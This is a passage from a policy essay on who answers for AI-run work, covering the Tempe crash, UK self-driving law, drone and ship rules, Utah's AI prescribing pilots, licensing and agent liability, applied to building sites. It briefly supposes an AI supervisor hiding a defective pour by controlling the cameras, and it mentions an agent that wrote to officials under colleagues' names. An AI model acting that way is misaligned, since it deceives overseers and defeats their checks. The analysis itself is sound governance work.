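Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability. She also wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, and its findings make Vasquez a less convincing example than the pilots. Vasquez had a working brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, and her employer had forbidden phones. Robohub's *Don't watch TV while safety driving* called watching television while monitoring a car presumably negligent. That seems right, because someone who takes a job watching for danger owes a duty to the people in the road, however dull the job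 is.

But her guilt doesn't settle whether Uber was also at fault. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) accepts that she was negligent but objects to her alone being held criminally liable after well-documented engineering failures. *What's my role* (2024) maps who was responsible for what in the crash. It finds that she was to blame for not monitoring the road, but also that Uber's shortfalls increased the burden of risk on her. Blaming one party more doesn't mean blaming another less, and Ontario's courts punished both Kazenelson and his employer for the same fall.

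The crumple zone argument is a better criticism of the operator's job than of the verdict. Uber made a person the last safeguard, in a task people do badly, and then removed the earlier safeguards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that AI providers can do the same with a "human in the loop", who takes on the liability while the provider disclaims what happens downstream. A contractor that keeps one bored site manager to approve an AI supervisor's instructions would be repeating this design.

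*Don't blame me* (2026) argues that taking dangerous choices away from the person on watch has a drawback. If a drone's software blocks the riskiest controls when a human takes over, the flight gets safer, but the human has less influence over the outcome and is less truly responsible for it, which undermines the reason for having a human there. On a building site, the added safety seems worth this loss. A safety lock on a swing stage leaves the foreman with one fewer decision to answer for, and nobody should want to give that decision back just to have a person to blame.

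### Britain: a company answers for the driving

Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* partly to avoid a repeat of the Tempe case. Before a car can drive itself on a British road, the government must authorise it and designate a company, the authorised self-driving entity, to answer for how it drives. The company will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good repute and financial standing, and it must keep the car up to the required standard as long as people use it.

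The official *Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the aim of that standard as safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers. Matching the average driver would be easier, since the average includes drunk and exhausted people.

Each authorisation covers a particular feature, such as motorway driving. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it must specify how the feature is engaged and disengaged, and the locations and circumstances in which it meets the test. It must also place the feature in one of two categories:

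- With a *user-in-charge* feature, someone in the car is in a position to take control but is not driving. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that this person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the feature is on. They must still be fit to drive, and must take over when the car issues a transition demand, a warning that gives them time to prepare. If they do nothing, the car has to cope safely by itself.
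- With a *no-user-in-charge* feature, as in a robotaxi, nobody in the car has that role. A company needs an operator's licence, and has to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

The immunity would not have helped Vasquez. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if it can do so safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to step in. Uber's test car needed someone to do that, so it could not have been authorised, and she would have been an ordinary driver.

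The government can suspend, vary or withdraw an authorisation. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* notes that a single traffic infraction by the car can be grounds for this. The government can also fine the company or order it to compensate people, even for "annoyance". Under a 2018 law, someone injured by a self-driving car claims from the car's insurer, which can then pursue whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't need to work out which piece of software failed.

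The strongest criminal penalties are for false or withheld safety information. The maximum is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence leads to a death or serious injury. Each company must nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it gives the regulator, and that person can be prosecuted along with the company. A carmaker that hid bad test results from the regulator, as Arconic hid its fire tests, would be committing a crime even if no one was hurt.

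If an honest company's car drives badly and kills someone, though, there may be no driving offence to charge anyone with. Prosecutors could try corporate manslaughter, but they would have to show a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. A licensing board would have the same difficulty with an engineer whose sensible checks missed an AI's mistake. Parliament decided that it was better to correct a company's software than to find a culprit for each crash, which is reasonable for cars because one update fixes the whole fleet.

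### American drones: from pilot to company

In the United States, a licensed remote pilot is now responsible for each small commercial drone flight and must normally keep the aircraft in sight. To fly beyond the pilot's sight, an operator needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, to replace these case-by-case waivers, which AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) calls cumbersome.

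Under Part 108, a company would hold a permit, or a certificate for larger and riskier operations, and would be responsible for the flights. It would appoint an operations supervisor with overall authority, and flight coordinators who could step in where the drone's design allowed it. Neither role would require a pilot's licence, because the drones would mostly fly themselves and one coordinator might oversee many drones.

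The company's duties would be heavier than a pilot's. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists tailored training, detailed records, staff who are qualified and fit for duty, cybersecurity measures, and government security checks on some employees. The company would also need approval for an area before flying there and normally have to stay below 400 feet, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025). A company that broke the rules could face FAA fines and lose its permit or certificate.

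Congress wanted the FAA to propose its Part 108 rule by September 2024, but the agency published the proposal in August 2025. It also missed the April 2026 deadline that a presidential order set for the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July and that the statutory deadline was 7 December.

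The FAA's proposed drone rule is disputed partly because, in some circumstances, it would require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone. There would be exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this question in January 2026, and Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

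The clause also matters for work on the ground. Many sites already give workers electronic tags so that machines can detect them. A rule modelled on Part 108 might make a labourer whose tag has a flat battery responsible for keeping clear of an excavator. The excavator's owner ought to be responsible for keeping it clear of the labourer, since the owner chose to bring it on to the site and the labourer may not know that the tag has failed.

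### Ships: the master stays

By contrast, a working group at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, the person in command, whatever the ship's degree of autonomy. The master may be ashore, in a remote operations centre, but must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns on a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time.

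The master's role in maritime law long predates computers and is unusually well protected. Under the main international convention on safety at sea, neither the owner nor the company operating the ship may prevent the master from taking a decision that the master judges necessary for safety. The company must also run a safety management system and appoint someone ashore with direct access to top management.

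That combination doesn't always spread the punishment evenly. When the cruise ship Costa Concordia hit rocks off Italy in 2012 after sailing too close to an island, 32 people died. The captain received 16 years in prison, and the company settled the criminal case against it for €1 million. The captain's guilt was much clearer than Vasquez's, but a master watching several ships on a screen in an office might be closer to her position.

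The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, gather experience with it, and bring a mandatory one into force in January 2032. A voluntary code isn't binding until a country writes it into law, so for now its effect on a ship depends on where the ship is registered.

| | British cars | American drones (proposed) | Autonomous ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the operation | The authorised company, or a licensed operator if nobody is in charge | The company holding the permit or certificate | A human master, alongside the shipping company |
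| Main sanctions | Loss of authorisation, fines, compensation orders, prison for hiding safety information | Loss of permit or certificate, fines | Loss of the master's certificate, detention of the ship, prosecution under national law |
| Who investigates accidents | Government inspectors who do not assign blame | The NTSB, for deaths and serious injuries | The country of registration, separately from any prosecution |
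| Timetable | Law passed in May 2024, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Final rule due by 7 December 2026 | Voluntary code planned for 2026, mandatory code for 2032 |

### What a building site could borrow

The British scheme would suit individual machines. A regulator could authorise a self-driving excavator or dump truck for stated conditions, such as a fenced area with nobody on foot, and hold one company responsible for how it moves. The Act's test, whether the machine is safe with nobody watching, would also help to settle the duties of people nearby. If the machine passes, they need no legal duty to watch it. If it fails, watching it has to be someone's only job, so the contractor shouldn't also put that person in charge of deliveries.

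Handing back control is harder on a building site than on a road. A car that can't continue safely can usually pull over. Stopping is the safe choice for most building work too, but a crane may have a load in the air, and if concrete stops arriving halfway through a pour, what has already been poured sets in a couple of hours and leaves a weak seam. An authorisation would have to specify, for each task, what the machine must do if nobody responds when it tries to hand back control.

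The drone model would change less. Safety law already makes employers responsible for their workers, and foremen have no equivalent of a pilot's licence for a company permit to replace. A site could usefully adopt two features of Part 108, the approval of an area before work begins and a named supervisor with authority over everything the software is doing there.

For an AI that directs a whole site, the ship is the best model, because somebody has to be able to overrule the people paying for the work. A site master with the same protection as a ship's master could have stopped Metron's swing stage or the work on the Miami bridge without the company's permission. The AI could do most of the watching and planning. It could also order work to stop, and only the master could lift that order.

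The master would still need protection from ending up in Vasquez's position. That means giving them decisions to make at hold points and limiting how many sites they can run. People can inspect the reinforcement before releasing a pour, but they can't keep watching a dashboard attentively for ten hours. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before testing on public roads. A building regulator could ask for the same kind of plan and require a new one whenever the contractor wanted to remove a person or a safeguard.

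### Where a site is unlike a road

Uber's software drove one mapped loop tens of thousands of times, but every building site is different and changes daily. A trench that is safe one day may have water in it the next. An authorisation that named locations, as Britain's does for cars, would be out of date within a week. It would have to name conditions, such as trench depth, soil type and the number of people nearby, and the software would have to detect when the site no longer met them.

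Proving that an AI supervisor is as safe as a careful human would also take a long time. At the current death rate in US construction, it would take about 30,000 worker-years without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that an AI supervisor did no worse, using the arithmetic that Tan applied to planted errors. If a typical project employs 100 people for 18 months, that is 200 projects. The software would probably have changed several times before the last project finished. A regulator would have to rely on more frequent events, such as unprotected trenches or people walking under loads, and check that they predict deaths.

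Sites are also temporary, and developers often set up a company for one project and wind it up afterwards. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government deal with an authorisation even when the authorised company no longer exists. This works because the government can take the company's cars off the road. It can't easily do the same with a block of flats where a hundred families live, so whoever answers for an AI that accepted hidden work would need insurance or a guarantor that lasted about as long as the building.

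The biggest difference is that a car has one driver, while a site may have 30 firms on it. The main contractor's AI might send a steel crew to the east side at ten o'clock, and the crane hire company's AI might swing a load over the same area five minutes later. Both systems could be working within their authorisations, and each company could have a log to prove it. The British Act makes a company responsible for each vehicle but doesn't put anyone in charge of the street.

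British construction law provides part of an answer by requiring a principal contractor to coordinate safety on any project with more than one contractor. In American practice, the general contractor usually has a similar but less clearly defined role. The principal or general contractor could appoint the site master, and other firms' AIs would be allowed on site only if they accepted the master's orders to stop. Suppliers of a system shared by several contractors might need separate approval, as Part 146, the companion to the drone rule, proposes for firms that sell services to many drone operators.

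The IMO's principle of one master at a time would then be very useful and require very little paperwork. The log would record the minute when the night manager took over from the day manager, so the two firms arguing about the crane would know which manager to ask.

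## Licensing the AI system, or the people who build it

Britain will hold a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. No US state has given an AI a professional licence, which is normally held by a person. Utah has come closest, by letting software make decisions that state law reserves for licensed prescribers.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, which sets a rule aside for one company and one product for a limited time while the state collects evidence. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

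### Renewing a prescription

The first medical agreement, signed in October 2025, was with a company called Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions that a human has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The list of medicines it could renew had about 190 entries, from vitamin D to blood thinners.

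The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the details against a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. Under the original agreement, physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they went out, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent.

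A physician's name still goes on every prescription, but Utah promises not to discipline a prescriber who relies on the software and does nothing except be the named prescriber. A physician can therefore put their name to a renewal they never saw without risking their licence, though patients can still sue. Missouri, by contrast, took Gillum's licence over a joint that another firm had redrawn. The Office describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with Utah's promise.

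Few results are available so far. Doctronic reported to the state that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026 and that the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic says that its software agreed with human doctors 97 percent of the time and that there were no adverse events. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November.

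Utah has also lengthened the first stage by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before the software can move to the next stage. If the groups match the classes in Doctronic's drug list, there are at least nine, so clearing them all would take at least 2,250 prescriptions. At the 2026 pace, that would take nearly three years, about as long as Utah lets any pilot run.

### A first prescription for acne

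In October 2026 Utah let software from another company, Nolla Health, diagnose acne and write initial prescriptions for it (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The Office describes a stricter sequence for pilots of this kind. At first, two physicians approve each prescription. The software moves to the next stage only if it agrees with them at least 95 percent of the time and misses no "hard stop" in hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a fact that must block the prescription, such as pregnancy. Weekly reviews follow, and these eventually give way to a monthly check of at least 10 percent of prescriptions.

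The software can prescribe only creams and gels, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe. If a patient has a severe reaction, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to checking everything. Building regulators could easily copy that last rule.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The Office also requires companies in these pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic bought a policy that explicitly covers its software. Self-insurance is a weaker safeguard because a startup promises to pay out of its own funds. The Office's published answers give no minimum amount, whereas Florida sets one for private building inspectors.

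### The doctors who wanted the pilot stopped

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused, saying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory, so the board could not stop software from taking over part of doctors' work.

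The state's answer covers only the first stage. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional after the early cases. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, thinks most of the medicines are low risk but warns that one approval tends to lead to a much larger role for AI (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in a year, which supports her warning.

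Critics also worry about information the software lacks. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require that the software have access to the patient's health record, and compared the benefits with what human prescribers usually know when they renew a drug.

Utah's Office has since sided with the critics on one point in a draft law, posted on 24 November and described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, meaningful review would not include checking a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, or review by someone with too many cases and too little time. The last description would also fit many engineers who seal AI drawings.

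The draft would still allow software to act without meaningful review, but only under an agreement like Doctronic's. Anyone who controlled the software could be sued as a health care provider, and the patient could recover full damages from any one of them. Mello had said that courts had not yet settled whether the company behind the AI was liable, a question this rule would resolve.

### What a clean record proves

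A licensing body that watched an AI get every case right would want to know how often it might still be wrong. The rule that Tan applied to planted errors gives the answer: after n independent cases without an error, the true error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

| Record without a single error | Error rate it rules out, with 95% confidence |
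|---|---|
| 100 patients (acne, approval in advance) | Above 3% |
| 250 prescriptions (one group of refills) | Above 1.2% |
| 500 patients (acne, end of full review) | Above 0.6% |
| 100,000 building-years | Above 3 in 100,000 a year |
| 4.3 million building-years | Above 7 in 10 million a year |

The last two rows use the targets in ASCE 7, the American standard for the loads that buildings must withstand. For an ordinary building, the target yearly probability of failure is 3 in 100,000 if the failure would be gradual and local, and 7 in 10 million if it would be sudden and widespread. To show that an AI's buildings met even the easier target, a regulator would need roughly 10,000 buildings to stand for ten years without a failure.

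The ASCE 7 target failure rates account for heavy loads and weak materials but not for blunders like the Hyatt Regency's two rods, so failures caused by an AI's blunders would add to those rates. Waiting for buildings to fail would be a terrible way to identify a bad AI, though a very bad one would be identified sooner. At 100 times the easier target rate, 1,000 building-years would produce about three failures.

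A young human engineer can get a licence without such a record, having proved nothing about collapses. It is still reasonable to ask more of software, because boards have watched people with similar training practise for a century. One engineer's bad habit also affects only that engineer's projects, whereas a flaw in an AI model appears in every building it works on at once. Because the buildings share the flaw, the cases aren't independent and the table is too generous.

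Prescriptions are different because there are many of them and most mistakes can be undone. Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, gets 0.5 percent wrong, and physicians check a tenth. Five patients a month get a bad renewal, and there is only a 41 percent chance that the sample includes any of them, so the checks do little to protect those patients. Over a year, the checks would find about six errors, enough to estimate the error rate and suspend the software if it is too high. That is a reasonable basis for a licence as long as a wrong renewal can usually be fixed with a phone call and a new prescription. That reasoning is weaker for the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, where a mistake can cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

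The Office applies the same principle and is less willing to run a test when the possible harm is more severe or harder to undo. On a building site, whether a mistake can be undone often depends on when someone catches it. If an AI wrongly accepts the reinforcing steel on Monday afternoon, the error does little damage as long as an inspector rechecks the steel before Tuesday's pour. Once the steel is covered in concrete, the error is much harder to fix and can do a great deal of damage.

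Even for frequent decisions, the cases that matter may be rare. If 500 people use the acne service and 20 of them are pregnant, a perfect record shows only that the AI probably misses no more than about 15 percent of pregnancies, because only those 20 cases tested it. A perfect record on 500 floors, ten of them short of steel, would be even weaker evidence that an AI can notice missing steel. A regulator would do better to build a few hundred defective mock-ups and see how many the AI catches.

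### Licences written for software

Some proposals would license clinical AI permanently. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would create a new type of health care provider that treats patients through AI and must carry malpractice insurance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version. A new provider would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human. If the state failed to decide within 90 days, the provider would get the provisional licence automatically, much as happens with building permits in Florida.

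An Iowa bill built on the same idea defines the licence holder as "a corporate or legal entity", so the AI itself would not hold the licence. Iowa and Idaho both considered versions in 2026, but neither passed one. The physician the company named as medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's decisions. Nurses and physicians quoted in AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* think the bill would weaken protection for patients.

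The American Medical Association also uses the word "licensure" in its October framework, but only for permission to operate in a defined clinical role, not for a licence to practise medicine. This use seems more accurate, because it describes something like approving a machine for stated conditions and doesn't imply that the machine has joined a profession.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. It would let an AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved, cleared or authorised it. Requiring both permissions is sensible because the agency can test a product and the state can supervise its use.

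Academics have worked out what a licence for clinical AI would involve. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* includes a table that matches each part of a clinician's licensing with an equivalent for AI. In place of a doctor's periodic knowledge tests, the AI would rerun updated benchmarks every year. Just as a hospital decides which procedures a surgeon may perform there, its AI committee would decide which of the AI's licensed tasks to allow, and it could switch the model off. Penn LDI also reports that a team led by Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the licensing system.

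The experience requirement would be an obstacle to an engineering licence for AI. NCEES's template calls for four years of experience, and few AI models stay in use that long. A model could work on thousands of projects in its first month, but they would be too recent to show whether its judgement was good. Revoking a person's licence removes a bad engineer and deters others, whereas revoking an AI's licence could deter only the company behind it. It would also take the AI out of use everywhere within minutes, stopping work on every site that depended on it.

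### Licensing the people instead

The alternative is to license only people, including those who build and run the AI. NSPE wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. In comments to the federal standards institute, it asked for a licensed engineer or certified person with the authority to approve or reject an AI project. It also told the White House budget office that voluntary standards were not enough and proposed third-party checks, with a professional engineer in responsible charge of evaluating the risk.

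The Tempe crash is the clearest example of why licensing engineers is attractive. If an engineer at Uber had been required to approve the one-second delay in braking, with a licence at stake, they might have refused.

Licensing the people who build AI systems faces several objections, some of them serious. Software engineers have shown little interest in licences. NCEES introduced a licensing exam for them in 2013, attracted 81 candidates, and dropped it after 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, withdrew from an earlier licensing effort in 1999 because it thought the field was too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything.

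NSPE's rule would also require more of AI developers than the law requires of aircraft designers. Most states exempt manufacturers' employees from engineering licensure, and regulators check the product instead. NSPE represents professional engineers, who would gain work from the rule.

The hardest problem with licensing the people who build the AI system is that they know too little about its decisions on a given project. California expects engineers who sign to be able to explain a project's decisions. Hundreds of people may have trained a general-purpose model, and none of them could explain why it accepted a particular weld, or would even know that someone was using it on a building site.

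NSPE's list of people is therefore too long. It makes good sense to license the engineer who sets up the AI to supervise a site, but little sense to license the person who trained the model. The engineer would choose what the AI may release, test it on planted defects and decide when it is no longer fit for the job, and could answer questions about all of that work. Their employer might still overrule them, so the law would have to protect them if they refuse to go along.

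### Why the AI itself can't hold one

In 2024, Utah barred its government from recognising AI, land, bodies of water, plants or the weather as legal persons. Idaho passed a similar ban in 2022. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop an AI from serving as a company director or manager. Utah's temporary agreements are open only to "a person", as the Utah Legislature defines the term, so Doctronic, rather than its software, signed one.

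Other laws protect the titles that go with a licence. Oregon bars chatbots from using the title "nurse" (Cooley, *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?*, 2025). California prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed person is providing the care, counts each use of a prohibited term as a separate violation, and lets the professional boards take violations to court (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). State engineering laws commonly restrict the title "engineer", so the company behind The AI Engineer, a wind turbine agent, might have to rename it if the company sold its services to the American public.

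Under these laws a state can still approve an AI for a task, but the AI can't owe duties or own money. Some scholars think it should be able to do both. Companies are legal persons even though they have no minds. Maritime law goes further and lets creditors sue a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay them. In 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and suggested that insurance could cover its mistakes. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

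For buildings, the idea's one advantage is that an AI with its own fund could outlast the developer's company. But a fund or a long insurance policy can do that without making the AI a person. Personhood would also let a contractor give its AI supervisor $1 million and legal responsibility for a $40 million building, then tell residents with cracked floors to claim from the AI. More than 150 experts objected to the European proposal in 2018, partly because it would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. Utah's draft law instead moves towards holding everyone who controls the software responsible.

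In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AIs own property and make contracts, so that the AIs would have something to lose by turning on people. If that worked, an AI that signs off on work could face a penalty it cares about, which AI has lacked. But an AI supervisor that could lose its property would also have a reason to hide a defective concrete pour, as human supervisors sometimes do, and its control of the cameras would make that easier.

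## Proposals to make AI agents accountable

An AI that cannot be licensed or own money cannot be held accountable for an accident. Some proposals accept this and would instead trace the AI's actions to a company, make a company pay, give an insurer a reason to inspect the AI, or build refusals into its software. A hypothetical accident shows what each would change.

Suppose a contractor is laying a sewer in an eight-foot-deep trench under a street. Its AI supervisor plans the work and sends orders to the crew's phones. A hire firm supplies the trench shields, steel frames that protect workers if the soil gives way, and its own AI agent reports deliveries. One morning that agent reports the shields as "delivered" when the lorry reaches the gate. The AI supervisor treats this as confirmation that they are in the trench and sends a labourer down. The side collapses and kills him. Part of the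 road also falls in, and a passing cyclist breaks her leg.

### Tracing an action to a company

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has developed much of the first proposal with several groups of co-authors. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI, meaning one running copy with its own user and history. Two copies of the same model can behave differently, so the model's name is not enough. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that aircraft's maintenance and incident records. If an agent starts other agents to do part of its work, linked identifiers would show which agent started them.

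An identifier also has to lead to someone a court can reach. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding and compares it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a registered driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it after an accident.

At the trench, agent identifiers would help establish what one firm's software told the other's. They would not be needed to find the contractor, whose name is on the fence. If each agent signed its messages with a cryptographic key, neither firm could dispute that the hire firm's agent had sent the word "delivered" and not "installed". Signatures would also have exposed Mona, the café agent that wrote to officials under its colleagues' names. In *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, the US standards institute NIST warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords,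 which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

Investigators also need a record that nobody has edited since the accident. One common method adds to each log entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes its code, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so hiding the change would require recalculating every later code. If the contractor sent the latest code to its insurer each evening, the recalculated codes would not match the insurer's copy.

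A tamper-evident log can still contain mistakes. The engineering platform that Schweidtmann built for the ammonia plant records where each value came from and whether each change has been proposed, checked or approved. A site log could do the same. It would list the shields as "delivered, reported by the hire firm's agent, not checked", and the software could block entry to the trench until the competent person had recorded them as installed. Used this way, the identity system would have prevented the accident, because the hire firm's agent would have had no authority to record the shields as installed.

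*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which role is accountable for each kind of failure, so that nobody has to search for a single culprit later. The sewer contract could make the site manager accountable for confirming that protection is in place, whichever firm's software reported it.

### What governments have so far

The US work is at the planning stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to link their actions to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* followed in October 2026. The demonstration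 project will begin with agents inside a single organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not cover a message from a hire firm's agent.

Singapore has gone further, though only with guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, and the government said in announcing it that humans are "ultimately accountable" (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). The framework ties each agent to a supervising person or department (CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added practices for third-party agents and for several agents working together, which is the situation at the trench. A contractor that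 ignored the framework would not break the law by doing so.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, including preserving evidence and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, and they cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaches the operator's controls. The AI supervisor at the trench did its assigned job badly, so the accident would probably not count. OSHA requires an employer to report a worker's death within eight hours, but the employer need not mention that an AI gave the order. Adding the agent's identifier and software version to that report would take almost no effort and would let OSHA notice if the same version had caused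 trouble on other sites.

Identifiers and logs help most with one of the five functions of a signature, finding someone who can pay. They also show what information the AI had when it gave the order, but not that it was competent. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest attaching certificates to show competence, but they also describe the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. TRUSTe often did no checking, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

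Binding every action to a human approval could also do harm. In an August post, NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without reading them. A site manager who approved 200 orders a day this way would have a tamper-proof record of 200 careless decisions, and would be easier to blame than Vasquez was. NIST points to "flight plans" as one remedy, in which the person approves a whole sequence of actions once and the agent works within it. On a site, the manager could approve the day's plan each morning and then give separate approval only at hold points, such as the first entry to a trench.

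### Agency law and its gap

Knowing which company ran the AI does not settle whether that company must pay. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. If a foreman carelessly sends a labourer into an unsafe trench and the labourer is injured, the foreman's employer is liable even if it chose and trained the foreman well. This is called vicarious liability, and it applies only if the foreman did something wrong.

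Software can't do wrong in that sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that US judges often consult, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. The cyclist would therefore have to prove that the contractor itself was careless, perhaps by letting the AI clear trenches for entry. If the AI had cleared 500 trenches without an accident, she might lose a case that she would have won against a firm with a careless human foreman.

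Some legal scholars, including Anat Lior in 2020, would close this gap by treating the AI like an employee. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that courts judge AI by objective standards of conduct, because it has no intentions to examine, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. A court would then hold the contractor liable, because a careful foreman would have looked in the trench before sending someone down on the strength of the word "delivered".

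No government had established a liability framework for autonomous agents by April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026). That is fair if it means legislation written specifically for agents, but ordinary law still applies, and the defence that the AI acted alone has had little success. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A court could also avoid the question of agency by finding that the contractor had a non-delegable duty, as the Missouri court did with Gillum.

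None of this would help the labourer's family much in the United States. Workers' compensation pays them a fixed benefit whoever was at fault, and in exchange they usually can't sue his employer. They would have to sue another company, such as the hire firm or the AI's supplier.

### Product liability and strict liability

The family's claim against the supplier will soon be easier to make in the European Union. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including AI that runs on a remote server. The maker must compensate people for death, injury or damage to private property caused by a defect in the software, even if the maker was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an AI supervisor that confuses a delivery with an installation is probably defective.

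The directive also makes the defect easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the agent's logs, and presume a defect if the maker refuses. A contractor that built its own AI supervisor would count as the maker. An AI supervisor bought in November 2026 would stay under the old rules until an update changed it substantially.

The directive has limits that matter in construction. The contractor could not claim for an excavator that fell into the trench, because the directive does not cover damage to property used only for work. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, although a defect in a building can stay hidden for much longer. Makers can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

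A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people suing the company that used the AI. If the cyclist proved that the contractor had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's bad order. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against the contractor therefore depend on each country's law.

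| Rule | Who pays the cyclist | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Contractor | The contractor was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the AI |
| Employer-style liability | Contractor | A careful foreman would not have given the order |
| Revised EU directive | Maker of the software | The software was defective and the defect caused her injury |
| Strict liability for the user | Contractor | The AI's order caused her injury |

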